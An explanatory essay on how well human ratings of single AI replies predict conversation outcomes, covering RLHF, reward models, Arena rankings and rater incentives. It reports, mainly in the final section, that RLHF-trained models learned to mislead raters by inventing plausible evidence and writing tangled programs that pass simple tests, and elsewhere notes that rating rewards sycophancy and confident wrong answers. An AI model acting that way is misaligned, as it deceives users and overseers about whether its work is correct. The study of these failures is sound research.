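# How well human ratings of single AI responses predict the outcomes of whole conversations

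## Single-response ratings and conversation outcomes

A single-response rating is a human judgment of one reply from an AI model, given as a score, a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two replies. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT collect these ratings in very large numbers, train models to earn good ones, and use them to compare finished models. People who use an assistant, though, often want something that takes more than one reply, such as a working program or a letter they can send. The conversation outcome is what the whole exchange leads to: whether the task got done, how long it took, how good a decision the user made, how satisfied she was at the end, and what she still had from it later. A rater who judges single replies sees almost none of this, but the ratings may still predict it. Whether they do is an empirical question with several parts, because "predict"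 has more than one meaning here.

Suppose a landlord has kept a former tenant's $1,200 deposit for damage that she mostly did not cause. She asks an assistant to help her write to him, and the conversation lasts eight turns, each made up of one message from her and one reply. The first reply is already a finished letter that is firm, courteous and well laid out. In her third message, she mentions that she did break a window blind. In her fifth, she asks whether to threaten court. By the eighth turn, she either has a letter she is willing to send or has given up.

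### How people rate a response

A rater gives a pairwise preference by comparing two responses and picking the better one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes this as one of the simplest and most common forms of feedback. Raters can also give each response a numerical score on its own, as crowdworkers did for the OpenAssistant dataset, according to the survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023). A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a score with two values, usually given by the user rather than a hired rater.

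Public arenas collect pairwise preferences from anyone who visits. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Its founders describe the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the models' names then appear. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer any follow-up messages until the visitor votes. A vote can therefore cover either a single reply or a short conversation.

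Absolute ratings can drift over time even when comparisons between the same models stay stable. Besides "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", Arena let voters choose "both are bad", which is an absolute judgment. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. So a 5 out of 7 from one year may not mean the same as a 5 from the next, while "A beats B" seems to remain reliable. However, a comparison alone doesn't show whether either response was good enough to use.

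### From one label to a trained model

Pairwise choices are easy to collect and awkward to train on, since a model in training needs a number for each response it writes. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired contests. It gives every response a hidden strength r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If two responses have equal strength r, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the stronger response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference in strength, adding 10 to every r leaves it unchanged, so no value of r means that a response is good enough.

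To train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) took prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface and added some that labelers had written. Models wrote several responses to each prompt, and about 40 contractors, following written instructions, ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. A single label records which response in a pair was ranked higher.

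The contractor's choice is then used to train the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. Training calculates the probability that the formula gives to the contractor's choice and adjusts the network to raise it. (Formally, it minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over pairs.) If the network already scored the chosen response, A, far above B, the adjustment is small; if it scored B higher, the adjustment is large. In a test that held out one group of contractors at a time, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor did.

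Then comes the step that gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The language model receives a prompt, writes one response, collects its reward and starts afresh with another prompt. In the plain version, training raises the average of

r(x, y) - β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt and y the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its weight.

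The episode ends with the response. A prompt may contain earlier turns of a conversation, but nothing the user says or does afterwards can affect the reward. The reward stays the same even if the polished letter fails to mention the broken blind and the landlord seizes on it.

OpenAI tested the result by asking contractors again, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it, because success shows that the model fits their judgments, not that those judgments capture what people care about. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by also asking contractors who had produced no training data. These contractors had much the same preferences, but they too judged one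 response at a time.

### How ratings are used in 2025 and 2026

Arena uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, except that r belongs to a model instead of a response. Arena counts only votes from anonymous battles, according to its *FAQ*. Its published code, *Arena-Rank* (released when the company was called LMArena), can also add features of the responses to the formula to adjust the ranking for style. The resulting gaps between models are small. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the standings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at the end of November 2026 with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 thirtieth with 1,482. If the points follow the usual chess scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, voters who name a winner would choose the first over the thirtieth about 56% of the time.

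Developers use the votes both before and after releasing a model. Arena lets them test unreleased variants under code names and, according to its *How It Works*, shares some of the feedback with them. Arena says its voters' preferences have changed how laboratories train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because developers can get this feedback before release. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, its AutoEvals have also ranked models since July 2026 using reward models built on millions of votes, so humans no longer make the individual ratings in those rankings. Arena also combined five million votes with explicit scoring rules as a training signal for an image generator. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a rival public ranking based on votes, *SEAL Showdown*.

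Arena has moved away from pairwise votes for ranking agents, which are assistants that use tools to carry out longer jobs. Its agent ranking assigns models to sessions at random and compares what happens. The first version recorded whether the user finally approved the work, whether praise outnumbered complaints, and whether the user accepted a fix after correcting the agent, along with two kinds of technical failure. Users can press approve or disapprove on every turn, and the last press on a task decides whether the task counts as a success, so a rating of a single response can also be the recorded outcome of the conversation.

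### What a conversation can achieve

For the tenant, task success could mean that she sends a letter, that the letter has its facts right, or that the landlord pays, so researchers have to specify which of these they recorded. Time is easier to measure. She spent eight turns, but might have needed only four if the assistant had begun by asking about the damage. The quality of her decision is a separate outcome. She decides well if she threatens court when she has a case and holds back when she has none, even if she then loses.

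Overall satisfaction is the tenant's own judgment at the end of the conversation, and it can be high even if her letter later fails. Later benefit appears only after weeks, when the deposit is returned or perhaps when she can write the next such letter alone. Companies also log engagement, which is how much people use a product, including messages, session length and return visits. Eight turns count as more engagement than four, whether the tenant continued because she was interested or because she was stuck.

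Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* that existing work tends to group naturalness, task completion and satisfaction under the label "human preference". Of the 21 multi-turn benchmarks from 2022 to 2024 that Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) list in *Beyond Single-Turn*, only one relies mainly on human judges. The rest use fixed rules or another language model. Some of these test success strictly, for example by checking whether code runs. Their scores are still test results rather than human ratings, so finding that they fail to predict what users achieve would not show that human ratings also fail.

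### Four differences between a rating and an outcome

Whether the contractor prefers letter A and whether the tenant gets her money back are separate measures that differ in what is judged, who judges it, when, and by what criterion.

Raters judge a single response, whereas an outcome is measured over a whole conversation. When a user asks for a letter, raters may prefer letter A to letter B as an opening reply, even though first asking the user "Was any of the damage yours?" would have led to a better letter than either.

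The judge changes from a third-party rater, who only reads the text, to a first-person rater, who had the conversation and wanted something from it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the customers' prompts and could misread what a customer intended. Arena's voters wrote their own prompts, though some may only want to see what the models do.

When a rater judges a response matters because its consequences take time to appear. OpenAI at first had its contractors mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this "required too much speculation" about how people would use the outputs. A hindsight rating, given after the rater has seen what the response led to, removes some of that guesswork.

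People can like a response that does not help them. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used single-turn Arena votes to estimate how much each of 29 properties sways a choice when the others are equal. A language model, GPT-4-Turbo, scored each response on those properties. A response with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning a human vote. Having fewer moderate errors gave it a 52% chance, and having fewer minor ones gave it 49%, which is no advantage. Voters also favoured responses that supported a stance they had expressed, and marked down responses that admitted limits. An assistant that tells the tenant it is unsure of her local deposit law would presumably lose votes. When GPT-4-Turbo did the judging, a response with fewer severe errors had a 76% chance of winning. But GPT-4-Turbo had also marked the errors, so part of the gap between it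 and the human voters may come from consistency between its own judgments.

A study that compares contractors' choices with users' success a month later changes four things at once: who judges, how much of the conversation they see, when they judge and what they are asked. If the two measures disagree, nobody can tell which of these to change in the ratings. Asking the same user, at the same moment, both how much she likes a letter and whether it does its job would isolate the effect of the question. HALIE, a framework for evaluating people's interaction with language models, similarly distinguishes process from output, users from outside judges, and preference from quality.

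### What "predict" can mean

Ratings predict outcomes at the response level if, of two responses to the same prompt, the better-rated one also leads to the better conversation. They predict outcomes at the model level if the model with the better average rating also has better conversation outcomes. Ratings can predict outcomes at either level without predicting them at the other.

Suppose, for simplicity, that assistant X's letters always lead to better conversations than assistant Y's, and that raters prefer X's letter 55% of the time. For any one pair of letters, their choice is barely better than a coin toss, but over 2,000 comparisons the standard error falls to about one percentage point, and X almost surely comes out ahead. Conversely, raters may be good at spotting the more useful of two drafts by the same assistant, but rate all of Y's letters higher because Y flatters everybody.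 Picking among Y's drafts by rating then works well, but the ranking of X against Y comes out wrong, and collecting more votes makes that ranking look more certain.

A rating that passed both tests could still fail as a training target. Raters judge responses that existing models write, whereas RLHF pushes a model towards whatever raises r, including kinds of response the raters seldom saw. If raters like long letters because they usually contain more of the facts, training may make letters longer without adding more of the facts.

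Studies mostly report how well ratings predict outcomes as a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a line that rises with the rating, 0 means there is no straight-line relation, and -1 means the points lie exactly on a line that falls as the rating rises.

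Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the models (or responses) by rating matches their order by outcome, regardless of the size of the gaps. It equals 1 whenever the two orders are the same, even if the top two are nearly tied on one measure and far apart on the other.

Either figure means little unless the reader knows whether each data point is a single conversation or an average for one assistant. Across a thousand conversations, the correlation between the rating of the first reply and the tenant's success might be 0.2, while the same data averaged by assistant might give 0.9. With only five assistants, even a rank correlation of 0.9 is modest evidence. Two rankings that differ only by a swap of two adjacent assistants have a correlation of 0.9, and a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of doing at least that well.

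## Why a well-rated response can lead to a worse conversation

When the tenant asks for a letter to her landlord, the first reply gives her some text and also affects what she types next. A rater judges the text. What the reply is worth to her depends on where the conversation goes from there, which can be written as an expected value:

V(m) = E[R(conversation) | history, response m]

Here m is the response, the history is everything before it, and R scores the finished conversation by whichever outcome matters, such as task success minus a penalty for time. E is the average over the ways the conversation could continue after m, weighted by their probability. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a response this way and trains a model to maximise it. The value depends partly on the assistant's later replies, since a good question helps little if the assistant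 then makes poor use of the answer.

### Guessing or asking first

Suppose that "write to my landlord about the deposit" could mean either a friendly reminder or a formal notice before going to court. The assistant can guess which one she wants, or it can ask. A right guess finishes the job in one turn. A wrong guess takes four more turns to put right, which makes five. Asking first always takes two. If the assistant has a 60% chance of guessing right, a guess costs on average

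0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 turns

so asking is faster. With a chance p of guessing right, the average is 5 - 4p turns, and the two options break even at p = 75%. Above that, the assistant should guess.

Suppose that raters compare a finished letter with a one-line question, and 70% prefer the letter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the letter, the slower choice, a reward advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If RLHF training then reaches the optimum of its objective, it multiplies the starting model's odds of guessing rather than asking by exp(0.85/β). With β at 0.1, a model that started out guessing and asking equally often would ask only about once in 4,800 tries.

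Better-informed raters would not fully solve this. Suppose the raters are users who know which letter they wanted and vote for whichever reply saves them turns. If the guess saves one turn for 60% of them and adds three turns for the other 40%, it wins the vote 60 to 40 even though it makes conversations longer on average. This happens because a vote records which reply was better for the voter, but not by how much. In this example, the majority favours the slower choice whenever the chance of a right guess is between 50% and 75%.

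The 70% is an assumption. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer complete but presumptuous answers, though they did not measure this. They tested whether it helps to delay the label by one exchange. They trained three small models to ask clarifying questions about factual queries, many of them ambiguous. In one version, an off-the-shelf reward model trained on single-turn preferences ranked the candidate questions. In the other, simulated users answered each question, and its rank depended on whether the model's final answer matched the one each user had in mind.

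The researchers scored the final answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when right answers are missing or wrong ones appear. Before either kind of training, the three models scored 25.9, 31.5 and 28.8. Training on the single-turn labels changed the scores to 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5, and training on the labels based on the later answer raised them to 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9.

The single-turn signal clearly helped one model and hardly changed the other two, while the delayed signal helped all three by at least five points. But no human rated these questions, so the experiment only compares a reward model with an outcome. The simulated user was also a language model that had been given the right answer. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints may have remained, which might partly explain why asking questions helped even on queries with only one reading.

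### Adding up the ratings

Wu and colleagues argue that rating every reply in a conversation and training the model to maximise the total may not solve this problem, because high ratings at each turn need not add up to a good result. In their example, an assistant helping with an article drafts an introduction and a conclusion that are each helpful on their own, but the article as a whole isn't coherent.

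Adding up the scores of individual replies also creates a technical problem. Adding the same number to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, but it can change which conversation has the higher total when they differ in length. If a reward model gives 5 points to every reply in the deposit example, guessing totals 13 points on average and asking totals 10, because guessing leads to more replies. Subtracting 6 from every score changes the totals to -2.6 and -2, so asking now has the higher total. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so they can't show which ranking is right.

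*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a grid game in which a player loses a point per step until reaching a goal. If the player gains a point per step instead, comparisons between paths of equal length give the same results, but the best strategy is never to reach the goal. Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem only because each episode ends after one response.

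An assistant that maximises its score one turn at a time can reach a worse outcome, even when the scores for each turn add up to the outcome. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) studies systems that choose which of several language models should reply at each turn. It measures the outcome as progress through a checklist and rewards each reply for the progress it adds, so the rewards sum to the final score. Taking the largest reward at every turn can still produce a lower total, because each reply influences the user's next message. Asking the tenant about damage, for example, would not complete any item on such a checklist, so it would earn no reward even if it saved many turns.

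Scoring only the finished conversation doesn't show which reply deserves credit for the outcome. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) therefore scores a clarifying question by the information it gets immediately plus an estimate of what it makes possible later.

### Hidden errors, changed behaviour and late benefits

Ratings can mislead when the request is clear, too. Suppose one letter confidently states the wrong legal deadline for returning a deposit, while another gives the right deadline and advises the tenant to check it. One rater in five looks up the deadline and picks the correct letter. The other four go by tone and pick the confident one. The wrong letter gets 80% of the votes, a reward gap of about 1.4, and the tenant learns of the error only when the landlord replies. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

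A reply can also change what the user does. The tenant would probably mention the broken blind in the first turn if the assistant asked about damage, but a polished letter gives them no particular reason to. *Position* (2026), a position paper that argues for training models to serve users' well-being, describes a more worrying case, in which a user is becoming more and more upset and the assistant keeps the conversation emotionally rewarding when it would do better to end it. Each reply may look kind to a rater who sees only that reply.

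Some benefits of a reply appear only after it has been rated. If the assistant made the tenant work through the letter herself, she might be able to write the next one alone, but the reply would look less helpful than a finished draft. *Position* argues that preferences collected within one session favour replies that feel supportive at the time, often through agreement and validation, even when disagreement or some discomfort would serve the user better later. This would encourage sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Position* argues for this effect but doesn't measure it.

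### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The outcome of a conversation is hard to measure, so people use something easier to measure, the rating of a single response, as a proxy. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. In training, the effect can be mild or harmful.

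The mild way this happens is through selection. Suppose each draft's rating is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, so that ratings and values have a correlation of about 0.7. An assistant writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest rating. Measured in standard deviations of true value, that draft's rating is on average 2.5 units above the mean, but its value is only 1.25 units above, because the highest-rated draft also tends to have an error in its favor. Choosing by true value would gain 1.77 units. The rating therefore overstates the chosen draft's advantage by a factor of two, but the draft is still better than average.

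Training does real harm only when it changes how ratings relate to value, as when letters get longer without containing more facts. The same can happen with confidence. Existing models may be right more often when their drafts sound confident, but once a model learns to sound confident about everything, its tone no longer helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Ratings then rise while outcomes get worse, because the tenant no longer sees the doubt that would have made her check the deadline.

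*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a chess example of a similar mistake. A player who wants only to win will often choose lines of play that capture the opponent's queen, because she expects the capture to help her win. A system that learns from her choices could wrongly learn that she wants to capture queens rather than to win. The example also suggests an objection to much of the argument so far, since the player's choices already take the future into account.

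### The case that raters already look ahead

The deposit example assumed that raters judge a reply as it stands, but Knox and colleagues argue that people don't judge behaviour this way. They describe two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car loses points for scraping the wall as it escapes a crash. In the second, it has lost no points yet but is about to hit the wall at speed. The second clip has the higher score, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

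Their alternative is that people compare actions by regret, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one available:

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) - Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the highest total reward a person can expect from situation s. Q\*(s, a) is the total she can expect if she takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of action a is the difference, V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. Both totals include later rewards, so a preference for low regret already accounts for what comes later.

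To test this, the researchers taught people a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid to a destination, losing points for each step and avoiding sheep. The players drove the van themselves before comparing pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better than summed points did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and random guessing scores 0.69). This means the regret model typically gave the choice that people made a probability of 57%, and the summed-points model gave it 54%. The difference is real but small, and much of what people chose remains unexplained.

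Another result supports the idea more directly. Among pairs of paths with the same difference in points, people still tended to choose the one that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The regret account counters the argument against using single-response ratings to train chat models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers do not explain why they train assistants for long dialogues as if each reply were the end of the task. If raters' choices reflect regret, however, this does no harm. The reward model then learns the negative of regret, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring reply at every turn is the best policy for the whole conversation, without simulating later turns. This changes how the learned score,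 r, is interpreted but not the training code.

The two accounts predict different votes in the deposit example. Asking is the best available action, so its regret is zero, while guessing has a regret of 0.6 turns. If one turn counts as one unit of reward, raters who judge by regret would choose the question about 65% of the time, whereas the earlier example assumed that 70% would choose the letter. Having real raters compare the two responses would test the accounts fairly directly. The van experiment can't replace that test, because its subjects had learned the rules and the exact penalty for every mistake, while a contractor who rates a letter to a landlord has had no such training in deposit disputes.

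Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible when they lack expertise. Marklund and Van Roy make this their main objection. In their example, a person wants a robot to cross a grid quickly to reach a treasure, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. She therefore prefers the path that goes left. A system that uses the true layout and treats her as knowing it too will infer that she values something on the left. In the same way, a rater who mistakenly thinks landlords give in to threats could teach an assistant to make them, even though she only wants the tenant to get her money back.

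To fix this, they model a choice as depending on the reward so far plus the rater's possibly mistaken forecast of what will follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. Given suitable data, this model lets a system learn what people want separately from what they believe. Comparisons of single replies to one prompt aren't enough, because each reply leads to a different situation and a choice reveals only the sum of the reward and the forecast. Raters would also have to compare longer stretches of conversation.

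Raters must predict the assistant's behaviour as well as the landlord's. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference between two unfinished answers can reverse when the judge imagines a worse continuation. The paper is mainly about reasoning steps, but the point also applies to responses that ask the user for details. A rater who has seen assistants ask for details and then ignore them has good reason to prefer the finished letter, but she will underrate an assistant that uses the details well.

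How far raters look ahead also depends on how researchers ask them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) returned to the van game and showed some people each path's regret, others its summed points, and a third group neither. Among the 124 participants, those shown a figure chose more in line with it, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to judge by regret also worked within the game, but only training to add up points carried over to a new game. The researchers suspect that judging by regret was more tiring. If so, telling raters to think about where a reply leads might help on familiar tasks but less on unfamiliar ones, and people who rate an assistant see a great variety of tasks.

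### When ratings and outcomes agree

Ratings should predict outcomes well when the request is clear, the answer is easy to check and the task is short. When the request is clear, the assistant has no advantage in asking a clarifying question first. In the deposit example, the complete-looking letter is also faster once the assistant has more than a 75% chance of guessing right. When everyone can check the answer, raters can see the errors, so they vote against the letter with the wrong deadline.

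Raters have little to forecast when a task is short. Knox and colleagues show that judging by regret and judging by summed reward give identical preferences when two paths start from the same place, involve no chance and finish the task, so it doesn't matter which account of raters is right for a reply that completes the job. Raters can also have little to forecast in a long task if its parts are independent. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* requires that the user's later messages not depend on the earlier dialogue. A user who pastes in ten unrelated sentences for translation, one after another, comes close to meeting this condition.

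Many requests fall between converting 3.5 miles to kilometres, which meets all three conditions, and the tenant's opening request, which meets none. For example, a programmer can immediately check whether a fix makes a failing test pass, but it may also make next month's changes harder.

The conditions can also change within a conversation. By the eighth turn, the tenant may only want the second paragraph cut to two sentences, and a stranger can judge that reply nearly as well as she can. If so, raters should be most reliable on late replies, when a better reply can no longer save many turns.

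## Who the raters are and what they are paid to do

A rater can skim the tenant's letter in thirty seconds, or take ten minutes and look up the rules on deposits. The choice depends partly on what the rater gains by being careful, which differs between kinds of raters.

Contractors work for a laboratory or a labelling company under written instructions, and they want to earn money and keep the job. Crowd workers pick up short tasks on platforms such as Prolific, where whoever sets a task can reject the work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used only crowd workers with a 100% approval record. Such workers have good reason to avoid a rejection, but that doesn't necessarily give them a reason to check facts. A domain expert, such as a housing lawyer, can spot more in the same time but costs more.

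Arena voters are unpaid, and they see the models' names after voting whether or not they voted carefully. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on it. Product users who press thumbs up or down usually needed the answer themselves. But a single rating hardly changes the answers they will get later, even when the company trains on these ratings, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update of GPT-4o.

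### The price of an extra minute

A hypothetical contractor earns $0.50 per comparison. At two minutes each, she completes 30 an hour and earns $15. At six minutes each, which might be enough time to look up the deadline for returning a deposit, she completes ten an hour and earns $5. The four extra minutes on each comparison cost her $1.00, the pay for two more comparisons.

Suppose the company audits 10% of her work, and haste makes her wrong 20 percentage points more often. Haste then adds 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 to the chance that an audit catches an error on any given comparison. Care pays only if

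0.02 × penalty ≥ $1.00

so the penalty for each caught error must be at least $50, the pay for 100 comparisons. Hardly anyone would accept such terms, because careful people make mistakes too. If she is still wrong on 10% of comparisons when she takes her time, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.10 × $50 = $0.50 per comparison, which is everything she earns.

Dismissal is a more practical threat, since a dismissed rater loses all later earnings from the job. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge answers about a text and kept 35 after a trial. They hired 20 to judge programs and kept 10, dropping people who submitted evaluations that seemed to come from ChatGPT or who tested programs carelessly.

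A company can also pay more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues gave raters up to three minutes to judge an answer and paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. A rater who used the full time would earn between $30 and $60 an hour. For judging programs, they paid $9 for a fully confident correct verdict and $1 for a fully confident wrong one. These bonuses require an answer key, and nobody has one for judging which of two letters would serve the tenant better.

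### What an audit can check

Without a key, an auditor can only offer a second opinion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how little this may reveal. In their model, a rater judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The rater and the auditor then agree with probability

(1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p - 1/2)(q - 1/2)

p is the chance that a careful rater picks the first response, and q is the chance that the auditor does. Over many comparisons, c is an average. If p and q are both 60%, c is only 0.04. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the auditor 52% of the time, compared with 50% for one who always flips a coin. If the gap in the invented example were two points instead of 20, the penalty would have to rise from $50 to $500.

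Real comparisons are often this close. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an auditor would have to check 100 to 500 items per rater to tell careful raters from less careful ones reasonably well, even under favourable assumptions. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, that is so much checking that the company might as well have the auditors do the labelling.

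Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice. A rater who answers at random gives the same answer half the time, while a careful rater might do so 95% of the time, even when other people would disagree with her. This method needs no auditor and distinguishes the two much faster. But it doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer letter, because she gives the same answer both times.

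In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with the word "helpful". Different raters may take it to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. The researchers still think consistency is worth checking. In their analysis of two existing datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, where a rater may have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot.

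Another approach is to hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these "golden questions" should have a clear answer and look like all the others. They find such questions by selecting the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label on more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by certainty.

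The method was tested on Prolific with 90 raters. Those who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one. The gap was wider than with conspicuous checks such as "Please select the first option". The comparison shows that golden questions help to find careful raters, but not that they make anyone more careful, because the raters were grouped by their answers.

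A rater's effort also depends on how the company turns these scores into pay. If it gives a fixed bonus for passing, she gains from doing just enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that checking more items makes the test more precise but also lets her reduce her effort closer to the minimum needed to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the fixed bonus with pay proportional to the score, measuring how much the company loses because it can't observe effort directly. With n checked items, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus and as 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about four under the fixed bonus and ten under proportional pay.

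Proportional pay looks like the better contract if the score measures what the company wants. But each of these checks compares a rater with an auditor, other raters or her own earlier answer, and none measures whether the user was better off. In the earlier example of two letters with different legal deadlines, four raters in five chose the confident letter with the wrong deadline. A reward model trained on many such choices could assign a high probability to the wrong letter being better. The pair might then become a golden question, and the one rater in five who looked up the deadline would fail it. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts screen the questions first, which would help if the experts also looked up the deadline.

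Raters can agree with each other more than with the facts, even when there is a right answer. When Wen and colleagues' raters judged programs, the correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's was 0.63, but the correlation between the raters' verdicts and the results of a full set of tests was 0.49. Paying these raters a bonus for agreement would have rewarded some of their shared mistakes.

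### What raters miss and what they reward

Hosking and colleagues studied such shared mistakes in 2023, using models that are weak by today's standards. One group of crowd workers marked responses for ten kinds of error, and another scored the same responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less. Workers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), presumably because they could easily see a refusal but had to look things up to find a factual error.

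These workers were paying attention. The researchers had planted some responses that answered a different prompt, and the workers gave the planted response the lower score more than 97% of the time. They also tended to mark the planted responses down for factual errors, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a response factually wrong. Their overall impression of a response seems to have affected how they judged its accuracy.

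In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers also counted errors in a subset of the responses. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more errors in the authoritative responses. The crowd workers thought the cautious responses had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

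The researchers knew what they were testing, so their count is not a neutral standard. The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality scores is also hard to interpret, since a confident tone may be justified when the answer is good. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the tone.

Voters in Arena's early days also liked longer responses. Li and colleagues found that length was among the three properties that most helped a response win when people wanted advice, conversation or factual knowledge, with other properties, including the amount of information, held equal. Length was not in the top three for creative writing or everyday tasks. Arena's style adjustment changes the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes could still learn to favour length.

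One of their results counts against the deposit example, which assumed that 70% of raters would prefer a finished letter to a question. When a request was unclear, the property voters liked second most was that the response clarified what the user meant. This suggests that voters value clarification, but the estimate compares responses of equal length and detail, and a one-line question is usually shorter and less detailed than a finished letter.

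Wen and colleagues studied what happens when training rewards a model for appealing to such raters. Their raters judged whether a single response was correct, and the researchers checked those judgments against an answer key, not against the outcome of a conversation. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and raters with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

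Researchers trained a question-answering model with a reward model built from arena votes. According to figures repeated in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), raters' approval rose 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers fell 1.8 points. For programs, approval rose 14.3 points with almost no gain in correctness.

| When the model was wrong both before and after training, raters accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
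|---|---|---|
| Answers about a passage (reward model from arena votes) | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). Training made the models better at inventing plausible evidence, and the trained models wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to write. One program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

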